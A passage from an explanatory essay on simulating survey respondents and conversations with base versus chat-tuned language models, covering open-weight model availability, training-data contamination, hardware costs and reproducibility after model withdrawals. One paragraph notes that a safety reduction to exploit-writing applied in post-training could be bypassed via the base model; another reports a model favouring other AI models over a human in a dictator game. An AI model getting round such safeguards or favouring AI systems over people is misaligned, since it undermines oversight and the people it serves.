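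Hu and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training penalizes. In the divergence that pretraining minimizes, each answer contributes

people's share × ln(people's share / model's share)

Suppose 10 percent of people give an answer and the model gives it 0.1 percent of the time. That answer adds 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46, to the divergence that pretraining minimizes. This is a large penalty, so the model learns to cover unusual answers. Reinforcement learning in post-training uses a divergence in the other direction, which weights each answer by the model's share and compares it with a target distribution that favors highly rewarded answers. If an answer has a 10 percent share in the target and a 0.1 percent share in the model, it contributes 0.001 × ln(0.01), or about −0.005. The model can therefore leave out that answer with almost no penalty and put nearly all its probability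 on one highly rewarded answer.

Part of the base models' coefficient may just reflect vagueness, because a model that gave every answer option an equal share would also get closer to the human answers as people disagreed more. The regression alone can't distinguish such a model from one that has learned how people are divided. The group differences in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study are better evidence that base models have learned this, because a model that always gave equal shares would show no differences between groups.

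The ranking also depends on how Hu and colleagues got the answers. They measured the probability base models gave each answer's letter as the next token, but asked chat-tuned models for percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' terms, this compares base models as emulators with chat-tuned models as estimators. When Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for chat-tuned models too, every one did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The prompt also suited the base models poorly, because it told them to act as a group of people and give no explanation. An interview transcript would have been more natural for a base model to continue.

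SimBench is good evidence that large chat-tuned models estimate well, but weak evidence that they play individuals well. In Hu and colleagues' statistical breakdown, post-training added about 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and took away about 1.7 by making their answers less varied.

Even the best chat-tuned models were often worse than a guess that gave every answer an equal share when predicting how people answer a test of manipulative attitudes, whether they believe conspiracy theories and how funny they find jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes it harder for them to represent disagreeable people, but they reported these results only for the top five models, all chat-tuned. Longer reasoning didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, perhaps because people don't work through a survey question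 step by step.

### Simulating a conversation

Answering a survey question means choosing from a short list, but many simulations have to produce conversation. Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of models on five collections of conversations. One came from Reddit, two from people's chats with AI assistants, and two from conversations in which people planned a trip or booked things like restaurants. At selected points, each model wrote eight versions of what the person would say next.

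One measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A good simulator should have about the same perplexity on human replies as on its own. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own. Post-training made human replies much harder for the model to predict, raising that perplexity to 32.2, and made its own replies very predictable, with a perplexity of 2.8.

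Another measure was MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and gives a score close to 1 when they are hard to tell apart. On Reddit, the same base model scored 0.97 and its chat-tuned version scored 0.77. The base model's eight replies were also more varied, equivalent to about 6.4 completely different replies, compared with 4.1 for the chat-tuned version.

The gap varied a lot between companies. Post-training had a much smaller effect on Mistral's 24B model, whose MAUVE score fell from 0.97 to 0.90 and whose perplexity on human replies rose from 10.7 to 13.4. Some post-training methods evidently preserve more of the base model's ability to simulate than others.

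In the trip-planning conversations, the simulated traveler had a private list of wishes. When asked "Hi, how are you doing today?", one person said they were fine, thanks, and a base model gave almost the same reply. A chat-tuned model said it was in town for the day and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions. The chat-tuned models tested averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, while real people averaged 0.9. A company that tested its travel assistant on these simulated customers would never find out whether the assistant could get real customers to say what they wanted.

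On one measure, the results depended on the model family. Kang and colleagues labeled what each message in the booking conversations did, such as giving information or making a request. The chat-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B matched the human mix of labels better than its base did, for single messages and sequences of two or three. The chat-tuned 14B version also did better than its base on single messages, and about equally well on sequences. In the other families, the base model usually came closer to the human mix.

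Base models sometimes lost track of the conversation altogether. In one chat, the real user asked the assistant which version it was, but one base model wrote "How can we make you the me?"

### Working around the problem

The simplest way to do without a base model is to use the chat-tuned model only as an estimator. The researcher gives it the question and the possible answers and asks for percentages that add up to 100. If the study needs individual respondents, a random number generator can draw answers according to those percentages, so the model never has to make a random choice.

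Asking for a list of 20 answers in one reply works in much the same way. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's lists matched the stated distributions almost perfectly, but the order of the answers was nearly the same every time. The model was apparently filling in the right proportions rather than making 20 separate choices. The old problem returned when they asked for a list of one.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also produced lists fairly close to all five stated distributions, so the ability to estimate doesn't come from post-training alone. Post-training makes this ability easier to use, because a chat-tuned model will answer a direct question about percentages.

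Estimation is much less useful when a study involves more than a few questions. Ten questions with five options each can be answered in about 9.8 million ways, too many for any model to list with percentages. If the researcher gets percentages for each question separately and draws the answers independently, a simulated person might strongly support higher taxes in one answer and strongly oppose them in the next. The method also doesn't produce reasons for the answers or any conversation. For a new population without survey data, nobody can check whether the percentages are right.

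Jang and colleagues suggest a second workaround for studies that need an answer from each simulated person. They randomly varied the option order, the question wording and the position of the person's description between calls. This lowered GPT-4o's distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. It also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the changes did more than add noise. But 0.36 is still much worse than the 0.22 from asking for percentages, and on questions with only two options the method made two of three open-weight models less accurate, one of them only slightly. Jang and colleagues don't know why reordering the options produces realistic differences between simulated people.

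Kang and colleagues' tandem system does need a base model, which writes several candidate replies. A chat-tuned model then reads the conversation and chooses one. In one version, the chat-tuned model first writes a plan of what the person believes and wants, then looks for a reply that fits. In a simpler version, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes. The chat-tuned model has to copy its choice word for word, because rewriting would bring back the assistant's style.

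A tandem system with Mistral's 24B base model as the writer and a chat-tuned Qwen3 14B as the selector best matched the human mix of messages in the booking conversations. Its MAUVE score there was 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the base model alone. On Reddit it scored 0.93, slightly below the base model's 0.97, and its replies were less varied.

Kang and colleagues also had Qwen3's chat-tuned model choose among candidates it had written itself. The MAUVE score dropped to 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 in the booking conversations. The selector can pick better replies, but it can't add variety that the candidates lack. The score also depends on which base model writes the candidates. With Qwen3's own base model, the tandem system scored 0.40 on the bookings, below the 0.71 that base model scored alone.

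Selection can also change the population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 percent of a base model's replies are hostile, and the selector rejects half of the hostile replies but only a tenth of the others. If the system takes the first reply that passes, the share of hostile replies is

(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82

or about 12 percent. The selector has removed many of the angry people without writing a word. A researcher who uses a tandem system should therefore count what the selector rejects.

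The selector only has to read the candidates and pick one, so it can be a closed model from any company. The writer has to be a base model, which for almost everyone now means an open-weight one.

Some researchers train a base model on human behavior instead. Centaur, for example, is Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Llama's chat-tuned version. Like a base model, it did better on questions where people disagreed. This approach requires a base model's weights or a company that offers fine-tuning on one.

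These workarounds are for researchers who want a realistic population. They don't help researchers study which characters a particular base model produces by default, because a selector or a list of percentages would replace that behavior.

### Do these results apply to closed frontier models?

Outsiders can test a closed chat-tuned model even when they can't access its base model. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of the total. When asked for single answers from stated distributions, the five models missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, but they were almost perfect when asked for lists. The gap between sampling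 and describing therefore exists in closed models too, though its size varies. Claude Opus 4.6's result on the Pew questions shows that a frontier assistant can be a good estimator.

Nobody outside the companies can show that the corresponding base models would be better emulators. Grief-Albert and colleagues say that the tradeoff might disappear in frontier models. In their tests, the larger Olmo base model was a slightly worse emulator than the smaller one. In SimBench, Qwen's base models improved with size, but Llama's 70B base model scored lower than its 8B one. These results give little basis for predicting how well a much larger base model would do.

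A stronger base model might produce more variety than a weaker one because it knows more about how different people think and write. But if it falls into stereotypes when the prompt is short, as janus found with GPT-4's base model, it might produce less. Including a long life story in the prompt might prevent this, but none of the four studies did so in its main comparison.

It is also unclear how much post-training affects closed models, because their makers don't publish all the details. Variety declined steadily across OLMo 2's stages, which suggests that more post-training reduces it. GPT-5.4's wider range of random numbers suggests that a company can limit this loss, intentionally or not. The open-weight base models may also be an imperfect baseline, since newer ones may have learned from assistants' text during pretraining. If so, the studies may have underestimated the effect of post-training.

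Anthropic's coin-flip experiment did compare a closed base model with its assistant version, and the result suggests the same conclusion, since only the assistant favored one side of the coin. But the experiment tested a preference about the model's next task, so it is weak evidence of how well either version would imitate voters.

Researchers can reasonably expect single answers from closed assistants to be too uniform, and can reasonably use those assistants to estimate percentages. It is unknown whether a closed base model would be better at emulation than an open-weight one.

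None of the four studies tested davinci-002 either, although it was still available when the first three came out. Grief-Albert and colleagues' emulation test requires 41,300 short answers per model (59 × 7 × 100). If each answer used 100 tokens, including the prompt, running the test on davinci-002 would have cost about eight dollars.

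## How far do open-weight base models fill the gap?

Anyone can download an open-weight base model, run it on their own hardware and keep it indefinitely. The largest ones have many times as many parameters as GPT-3 and are almost certainly much better at predicting text than davinci-002 was. A researcher with the weights can also see the probability of every token in the vocabulary, while OpenAI's endpoint listed only the top five. But these models are still imperfect replacements, because many of them have probably learned from text written by AI assistants, and the biggest need hardware that few researchers have.

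### What can be downloaded

A developer releasing open weights can publish the chat-tuned model, the base model or both. The table lists large models from nine families, some of which have newer models than the ones shown. For example, IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, the page for a 2026 model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, includes Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Mistral Small 4 in its comparisons.

| Family | Model | Released | Base weights |
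|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | 2026 | Published |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (552 billion) | September 2026 | None in the announcement |
| Kimi | K2 (1 trillion) | July 2025 | Published |
| Kimi | K3 and K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) | July and November 2026 | Unclear |
| GLM | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Unclear |
| Qwen | Qwen3 235B | 2025 | Not published by July 2025 |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Published |
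| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | December 2025 | Published |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Published |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Not published |
| Olmo | Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | Published |

The largest base model in the table that is clearly available is V4-Pro-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published alongside a smaller one, V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters. Both have a context window of a million tokens, about sixty times that of davinci-002. On the download page for V4-Pro-Base, a user called kartik1911 proposed adding a 200-line description (*Create README.md*), which suggests that there wasn't one.

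DeepSeek may not have published a base version of its next model, V4.1 Flash. The announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) links to one set of weights and a technical report, and does not mention a base version. The company reports that V4.1 Flash beats V4 Pro on benchmarks after a new kind of pretraining and more reinforcement learning. The model also, unusually, uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. If DeepSeek releases a base version, anyone looming with it should therefore check whether a passage has the same effect when the model has just written it as when the researcher sends it back in the prompt.

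Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, published a base version of Kimi K2. According to the South China Morning Post, it was meant for researchers and developers who wanted full control over further training. It is less clear whether K3 has a base version. The download pages for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* and for *GLM-5.3*, the newest large model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, label both models "conversational". Those labels describe the chat-tuned models and don't rule out separate base releases.

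When Moonshot compared K2's base model with those of other companies, it had to use the previous-generation Qwen2.5 72B because the base model of Qwen3 235B wasn't public at the time (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*).

Safety may give developers a new reason to hold base models back. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Maier also concludes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If Moonshot reduced this ability during post-training, the base model would lack the reduction, and attackers could get around it by using the base model if Moonshot published it.

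### What the lag behind closed models measures

Open-weight models are often described as a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the gap from an index of benchmark scores compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

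On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

These figures compare chat-tuned models, so they don't measure the gap between base models. For example, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was 64. If Maier is right that they have the same base, Moonshot closed part of the gap through post-training alone. In that case, the improvement would not have helped simulator researchers, even those with access to the base.

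A better comparison would measure how well each base model predicts human text that none of them could have seen in training. Researchers can't simply compare perplexity per token, because models split text into tokens differently. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that one tokenizer used an average of 2.12 tokens per word on Wikipedia articles and a smaller one used 2.31. Suppose a model with the first tokenizer has a perplexity of 12, and a model with the second has a perplexity of 10.5. The number of bits each needs per word is

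2.12 × log₂(12) ≈ 7.60

2.31 × log₂(10.5) ≈ 7.84

One base model can score better per token than another but predict the text worse. Anyone with enough hardware can make this comparison between open-weight base models, but only the companies can make it for closed ones.

However small the gap, Kimi's base can't show a researcher what Claude Fable 5.2 was like before post-training.

### How assistant text gets into a base model

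After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people began posting chatbot answers on forums, in reviews and on their own websites, and web crawlers collected them. Developers usually filter crawled text for quality before training on it, and a filter that favors clear, well-organized prose may keep a larger share of the chatbot answers than of the angry or careless posts around them.

Developers also add assistant-like text on purpose. In mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, they switch to a smaller collection of selected text that often includes worked solutions, instructions with good answers, and text written by other models. They also lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. Text from this stage can have a large influence for its size because little or no later pretraining dilutes it.

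A model mid-trained on curated text can still be called a base model, since it hasn't had a separate round of training as an assistant. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, describes five of its base models. Each was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of curated text, which made up about 16 percent of the smallest model's training text but only about 2 percent of the largest's. Models with the same recipe and "base" label can therefore differ widely in how much of their training text came from mid-training.

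The persona formula gives an idea of what extra assistant text might do. Suppose one training document in 1,000 is a chat transcript, and a transcript is 50 times as likely as other documents to begin with the bare question about a landlord who won't fix the heating. After reading that question, the model should give the Assistant a weight of

(0.001 × 50) / (0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. If transcripts made up 20 percent of the documents instead, the weight would be about 93 percent. A real model wouldn't forget its earlier training and adopt the mid-training mix completely, so its weight would probably be somewhere in between.

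A longer prompt can overcome much of this. The opening of the Millbrook town minutes might be 1,000 times less likely in a chat transcript than in other documents. Even if 20 percent of the documents were transcripts, the Assistant's weight would then be only about 0.025 percent. Assistant text should therefore do the most damage to research on which characters a model produces by default, where the prompt is short or empty. It may have little effect on a pollster's results when the prompt begins with several pages of interview.

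A base model may be right to predict chatbot text, because the web now contains many chatbot conversations. It is more serious if the model gives an assistant's manner to characters who shouldn't have it. Researchers could test for this by having the model continue documents where an assistant makes no sense, such as a newsgroup argument from 1998, and checking whether the posters keep apologizing and offering balanced lists of options.

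### How can a researcher tell?

*Getting Started with Base Models* describes the Llama models and some Gemini models as "annealed", its term for base models that a late training stage has made less useful to work with directly. Its list of good base models consists of code-davinci-002, GPT-4's base model, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, although it calls Gemma 2 "cursed". These judgments are based on users' experience, and the guide gives no scores.

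It suggests two tests. The first is to ask the model for random numbers and see whether it keeps choosing the same one. A narrow set of answers is a warning sign, though people also have favorite numbers, and a base model should reproduce some of that preference.

The second test is to measure how likely the model is to reply in the style of an assistant. A researcher could write a question as it might appear on a forum and add up the probabilities of typical assistant openings, such as "I'm sorry to hear that". If the total rises from 2 percent before mid-training to 20 percent afterwards, the odds have gone from about 0.02 to 0.25, a twelvefold increase. The researcher would need many questions and several kinds of document, because a single prompt might resemble something in the mid-training data.

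The published evidence is mostly indirect. In Jang and colleagues' sampling tests, base models followed the stated distributions more closely than their chat-tuned versions did, so any assistant text in their training data had not yet made them sample like assistants. But those models were small, and a test of random choices doesn't show whose voice a model adopts.

### davinci-002 as a clean sample

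In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the linguists Milička, Marklová and Cvrček tested how well 16 models could continue a text in its original style. They chose davinci-002 partly because they couldn't rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral had trained on the output of other language models. They compared davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before the first atomic tests and is therefore free of their fallout.

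The English test used texts of many kinds from a collection of contemporary British writing. Each model received the first 500 words of a text and wrote a continuation, which was compared with the rest of the original. The base models needed no instructions, but the chat-tuned models needed a system prompt telling them to continue in the same style, because they otherwise tended to treat the text as a task, for example by summarizing it or answering questions in it.

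A program counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six dimensions. One dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative writing, for example. A human author's style also changes between the first part of a text and the second, so Milička and colleagues used that change as a yardstick. For each dimension d, they calculated

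b_d = (average difference between original and continuation) / (standard error of the change within human texts)

They then combined the six results into one score, where 0 would be a perfect match:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + b₄² + b₅² + b₆²)

davinci-002 did very well, especially on the third dimension. This dimension separates writing that relies on the situation, with words like "here" and "yesterday", from writing that spells out what it refers to. Most other models became more explicit than the original authors. Milička and colleagues think davinci-002 probably avoided this because it had no post-training and was the last model not trained on earlier models' output.

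However, the best model was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Its average shift was comparable to the change between the two parts of a human text, while davinci-002 shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. A newer base model that may have read chatbot text can evidently still imitate human style very well. This doesn't show that such text is harmless, because Llama 3.1 405B is very large and its size may have offset any harm. To isolate the effect of chatbot text, someone would have to train the same model with and without it.

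The benchmark also measures only style. A simulated commuter could use the right mix of pronouns and verb tenses while expressing opinions that no real commuter has.

Open-weight models filled much less of the gap in Czech. Most of the base models, including Llama, either repeated themselves or switched to English, and Milička and colleagues concluded that no truly functional base model existed for the language. The best Czech result came from a chat-tuned model, Claude 3 Opus, whose score of almost 40 would have been among the worst in English.

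davinci-002 isn't the only clean sample. GPT-2, from 2019, is still available to download, and so is BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers published in July 2022. Both predate ChatGPT. They are also much weaker than current models and can read only one or two thousand tokens, which is too little for a long life story or a full town meeting.

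### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Some developers now publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can use these to study the model as it was before mid-training, or to find out when a behavior appeared.

Ai2 released its Olmicro models on November 30, 2026, in five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 also published the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. In most stages it saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, so a researcher could give the landlord question to dozens of versions of the same model and plot how often an assistant answers.

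An earlier checkpoint has seen less assistant text than the final model, but it has also had less training, and its learning rate was usually still high, which tends to make its predictions worse. If it writes more varied characters, part of that variety may be noise. A fairer comparison would start from the checkpoint before mid-training and finish training it twice, once on Ai2's curated text and once on ordinary web pages, with the same falling learning rate. Ai2 released everything needed to resume training from a checkpoint.

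Going back also doesn't remove any chatbot text from the main crawl. To do that, a researcher would have to filter the data and retrain the model from scratch. According to Ai2, pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, or 192 processor-hours. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, that would cost about $1,000, so a university group could afford to train it with and without chatbot text. The largest Olmicro took about a week on 128 processors, which would cost more than $100,000 at the same rate.

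OpenEuroLLM, a European research consortium, released a larger documented model, Prelude 9B, on December 2, 2026. It is a base model with about nine billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version hasn't come out yet. The consortium trained it on about ten trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate during the last two trillion. GeekRadar reports that the consortium published checkpoints from before and after this final phase but is still preparing the data used in it for release. Researchers can therefore measure whether Prelude became more like an assistant during the final phase, but they can't yet trace any change to particular texts.

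Prelude might also help with languages that earlier base models handled badly. OpenEuroLLM planned to devote about 20 percent of the training text to 36 target languages, and the rest to English, code and mathematics. That 20 percent is roughly 2 trillion tokens, an average of about 56 billion per language, though the shares are unequal. The Czech test is worth repeating on this model.

IFM, the Abu Dhabi institute, made the most ambitious of these releases in September 2026. Its K2 Horizon family has six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. IFM's own pages show that it hadn't yet released intermediate checkpoints for every model, although Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) described the release as including them. IFM had released them for the 7B model, with separate labels for the end of pretraining and the end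 of each mid-training stage. For the 32B model, it had published a version from partway through the final training and promised the rest (IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*). For the 375B model, it had released only the final checkpoint (IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*).

### Are the documented models big enough?

Small open-weight base models may be large enough to simulate survey answers. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, a 7B base model was a slightly better emulator than a 32B one from the same family, so Prelude 9B and K2 Horizon 7B are reasonable sizes. Olmicro is a riskier choice. The base version of Qwen2.5 3B, which is about the size of the largest Olmicro, scored only a little better on SimBench than predicting an equal share for every answer would.

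Ai2 reports that the largest Olmicro roughly matches another strong 3B model. Ai2's tests cover reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding, but none measures whether a model can keep five speakers distinct when simulating a town meeting. There is also little reason to expect a model with 2.7 billion parameters to infer an author's views as well as janus found GPT-4's base model could.

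Early checkpoints also have shorter context windows. K2 Horizon models can process about 524,000 tokens only from mid-training onward, and Olmicro reaches its limit of about 64,000 in a stage after mid-training. A researcher who uses an earlier checkpoint to avoid the curated text therefore has much less room for a long life story or transcript.

The small documented models are therefore best suited to studying how an assistant's character gets into a base model. For rich characters and long scenes, a researcher would want something like V4-Pro-Base or Llama 3.1 405B, but wouldn't know exactly what it was trained on. If IFM publishes the promised checkpoints of its 375B model, researchers will have a large model with documented training data.

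### What it takes to run a large base model

The memory needed for a model's weights is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Many developers publish weights with 16 bits per parameter. Others use 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory by rounding the numbers. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone and the minimum number of 141-gigabyte Nvidia H200 processors that could hold them. Total memory use is higher because the server also has to store the text it is processing.

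| Base model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H200 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 2.7B | 16 | 5.4 GB | 1 |
| Prelude 9B | 16 | 18 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-Base | About 8 | 284 GB | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 203 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-Base | About 8 | 1,600 GB | 12 |

In practice, a model of about 400 billion parameters at 16 bits needs a full server with eight processors. IFM tested its 375B model on one server with eight H200s, and *K2 Horizon 375B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, also splits the model across eight processors. The largest models need more than one such server. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts Kimi K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes, even after compression to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

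Many large models use only part of the network for each token. K2 Horizon's 375B model uses 23 billion parameters per token, and V4-Pro-Base uses 49 billion. This makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next token may use a different part of the network. Llama 3.1 405B always uses all its parameters, so it does about eighteen times as much arithmetic per token as the K2 Horizon model.

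Rounding the weights makes a large model much cheaper to run. IFM says an 8-bit version of its 375B model performs much like the 16-bit version on its tests. But those tests mostly check whether the model gets the right answer, and simulation research also depends on the probabilities of unusual answers. Researchers using a rounded model should first compare its log probabilities with the original's on a small sample.

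OpenAI charged for each token, but a rented server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose eight H200s cost $24 an hour. An hour of looming by hand might use 200,000 tokens, which would have cost 40 cents on davinci-002, so the server is sixty times as expensive. A large batch makes better use of the server. If it handled 2,000 tokens per second, Grief-Albert and colleagues' emulation test would take about 34 minutes and cost about $14, compared with about $8 on davinci-002.

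Some companies host open-weight base models and charge by the token, which solves the problem for people who work by hand. *Getting Started with Base Models* lists Hyperbolic, which offered Llama 3.1 405B, and Together, which offered Mixtral 8x7B, an older and much smaller model from Mistral. The guide is undated and these services may have changed, since hosting companies also drop models that few people use. But when one does, a researcher can move the same weights to another host or a rented server.

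Small models can run on an ordinary computer. The guide shows how to run one with llama.cpp, a free program, using a compressed one-billion-parameter Llama model that takes up 800 megabytes. Both llama.cpp and vLLM accept requests in the format of OpenAI's completions endpoint, so programs written for davinci-002 may need little more than a new address and model name. llama.cpp returns one continuation per request, and the guide recommends vLLM to anyone who wants several.

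These programs can also send raw text to a chat-tuned open-weight model, without the role markers that a closed company's chat endpoint adds. An outsider could then repeat the coin-flip test by letting the model finish the user's message. Some developers have retrained chat-tuned open weights to predict plain text again. This produces a new model that behaves more like a base model, but it doesn't restore the original one.

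## What has the withdrawal done to the research?

The withdrawal has most clearly damaged reproducibility. Nobody can rerun an experiment on a model that has been withdrawn, so some well-known results in this field can no longer be fully checked. Staff at the AI companies can also run experiments on current base models that outsiders can't repeat. It is much harder to show that the withdrawal changed which models researchers use. Several early simulation studies used chat-tuned models while base models were still on sale, and one group that strongly preferred base models had moved to open weights before OpenAI announced its last shutdown.

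### Results that nobody can check

The best-known figure for lost reproducibility is the count of 96 papers on Codex from the blog AI Snake Oil. The bloggers searched only computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, and called the result a likely undercount because it left out drafts and papers submitted elsewhere. But the count is too broad to measure the damage to simulation research, because most of the 96 papers were probably about programming and some may mention Codex without reporting any use of it.

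As the bloggers pointed out, a rerun on a newer model can't settle whether the original result was right. Suppose a study on davinci-002 found a correlation of 0.70 between simulated and human answers, and a second group gets 0.50 on gpt-5.4-mini, one of the replacements OpenAI recommends. The difference has two parts:

original − replacement = (original − rerun on davinci-002) + (rerun on davinci-002 − replacement)

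A rerun on davinci-002 would separate the effect of changing models from any mistake or luck in the original study, but nobody has been able to do one since September 2026. A result of 0.69 would mean that nearly all of the difference came from the change of model, while 0.51 would mean that the first group probably made a mistake or got lucky. The replacement is also chat-tuned, and Jang and colleagues found that such a model can give the same answer in all 200 calls, so it might fail to reproduce a varied set of answers even if the original study was sound.

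Saved data helps a little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. In this method, a language model answers a survey as a series of people whose descriptions come from real respondents. In one test, they gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions from an American election survey and had it predict the twelfth. They then checked whether pairs of answers were as closely associated in the simulated data as in the human data.

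*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) recomputed the match in this test from GPT-3's original sample and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of associations. The paper also tried 66 ways of setting up the same general task. Among those that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

Other researchers can still check Argyle and colleagues' arithmetic, but they can't draw a new sample from davinci to see whether 0.72 was typical. A lower figure from a newer model would be weak evidence about the original result, because the setup alone can make the match look weak or strong.

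The withdrawal of models has also affected studies of chat-tuned models. In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023), text-davinci-003 played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share. The model typically gave about a third of the sum to other AI models but only 22 percent to the human experimenter. Johnson and Obradovich suggested repeating the experiment over time to trace how such behavior develops. Others can do that with newer models, but they can no longer run extra controls on text-davinci-003, such as changing the recipients' names to see whether the gap remains.

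A shutdown can also interrupt a study in progress. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) analyzed five models and dropped five others. Three of the dropped models were closed, chat-tuned models that their makers had deprecated: o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Haiku during the study.

Researchers can also lose access to open-weight models if they rely on someone else's server. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A ninth, from DeepSeek, had returned no usable answers. Sarkar later suspected that the test program had stopped waiting too soon, but the host had retired the model by then, so the cause is still unknown. Unlike davinci-002, the withdrawn models can still run on another server.

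### Threats to inference from closed models

Shutdowns are one case of a wider problem. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a closed model can undermine a scientific conclusion. The paper covers language model research in general, but all three apply to simulation.

Michaelov and colleagues call the first the versioning problem. Suppose a researcher asks simulated commuters about the gas tax in March, then adds a news story to the prompt and asks again in June, and support rises by ten points. If the company changed the model in between without changing its name, the news may not have caused the rise. They cite a test of recognizing prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still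 available, so nobody can investigate further.

Closed products create a credit assignment problem because they usually contain more than a language model. They may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a reasoning step. If a simulated commuter who should be furious turns out polite, the researcher can't tell whether post-training, a hidden instruction or a filter is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues give the original GPT-3 as an example of a language model hosted without these additions. Argyle and colleagues, who used GPT-3 in 2022, could therefore attribute their results to the model more confidently than a customer of the same company can now.

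The third problem, information restriction, is that most closed products return only text, not probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater instead. Researchers learn less from a model's first choice of stuffing than from whether it gives "leaves", which is unusual but would work, a higher probability than "water", which wouldn't. Simulation researchers often need the same kind of comparison. For example, they might want to know whether a long drive to work makes Mrs. Doyle more likely to threaten to leave town, even if she would rarely make that threat either way.

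Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that returns the probability of any token the researcher chooses. Researchers can instead ask a chat-tuned model which remark Mrs. Doyle would make, but that tests the Assistant's judgment about her.

They conclude that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof. A researcher could use one to show, for example, that a chat-tuned model can write a convincing quarrel between neighbors. They consider closed models generally unsuitable for measuring, comparing or explaining how models behave, and they want reviewers to be able to reject papers that ignore these problems.

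Michaelov and colleagues make an argument about method and don't measure how many published findings are wrong. Their argument matters less to a pollster who checks every batch of simulated answers against fresh human data, since that pollster doesn't have to assume the model hasn't changed since last year.

### Which models simulation papers have used

No one seems to have properly surveyed model choice yet. Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *More Parameters Than Populations*, found 189 papers on the use of language models in survey research, but had not yet recorded which models each paper discussed. The studies below are therefore examples, and other papers may show a different pattern.

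Argyle and colleagues used davinci and described GPT-3 as one of the largest language models available to the public. They relied on its log probabilities, for example to estimate how a simulated person voted in 2016.

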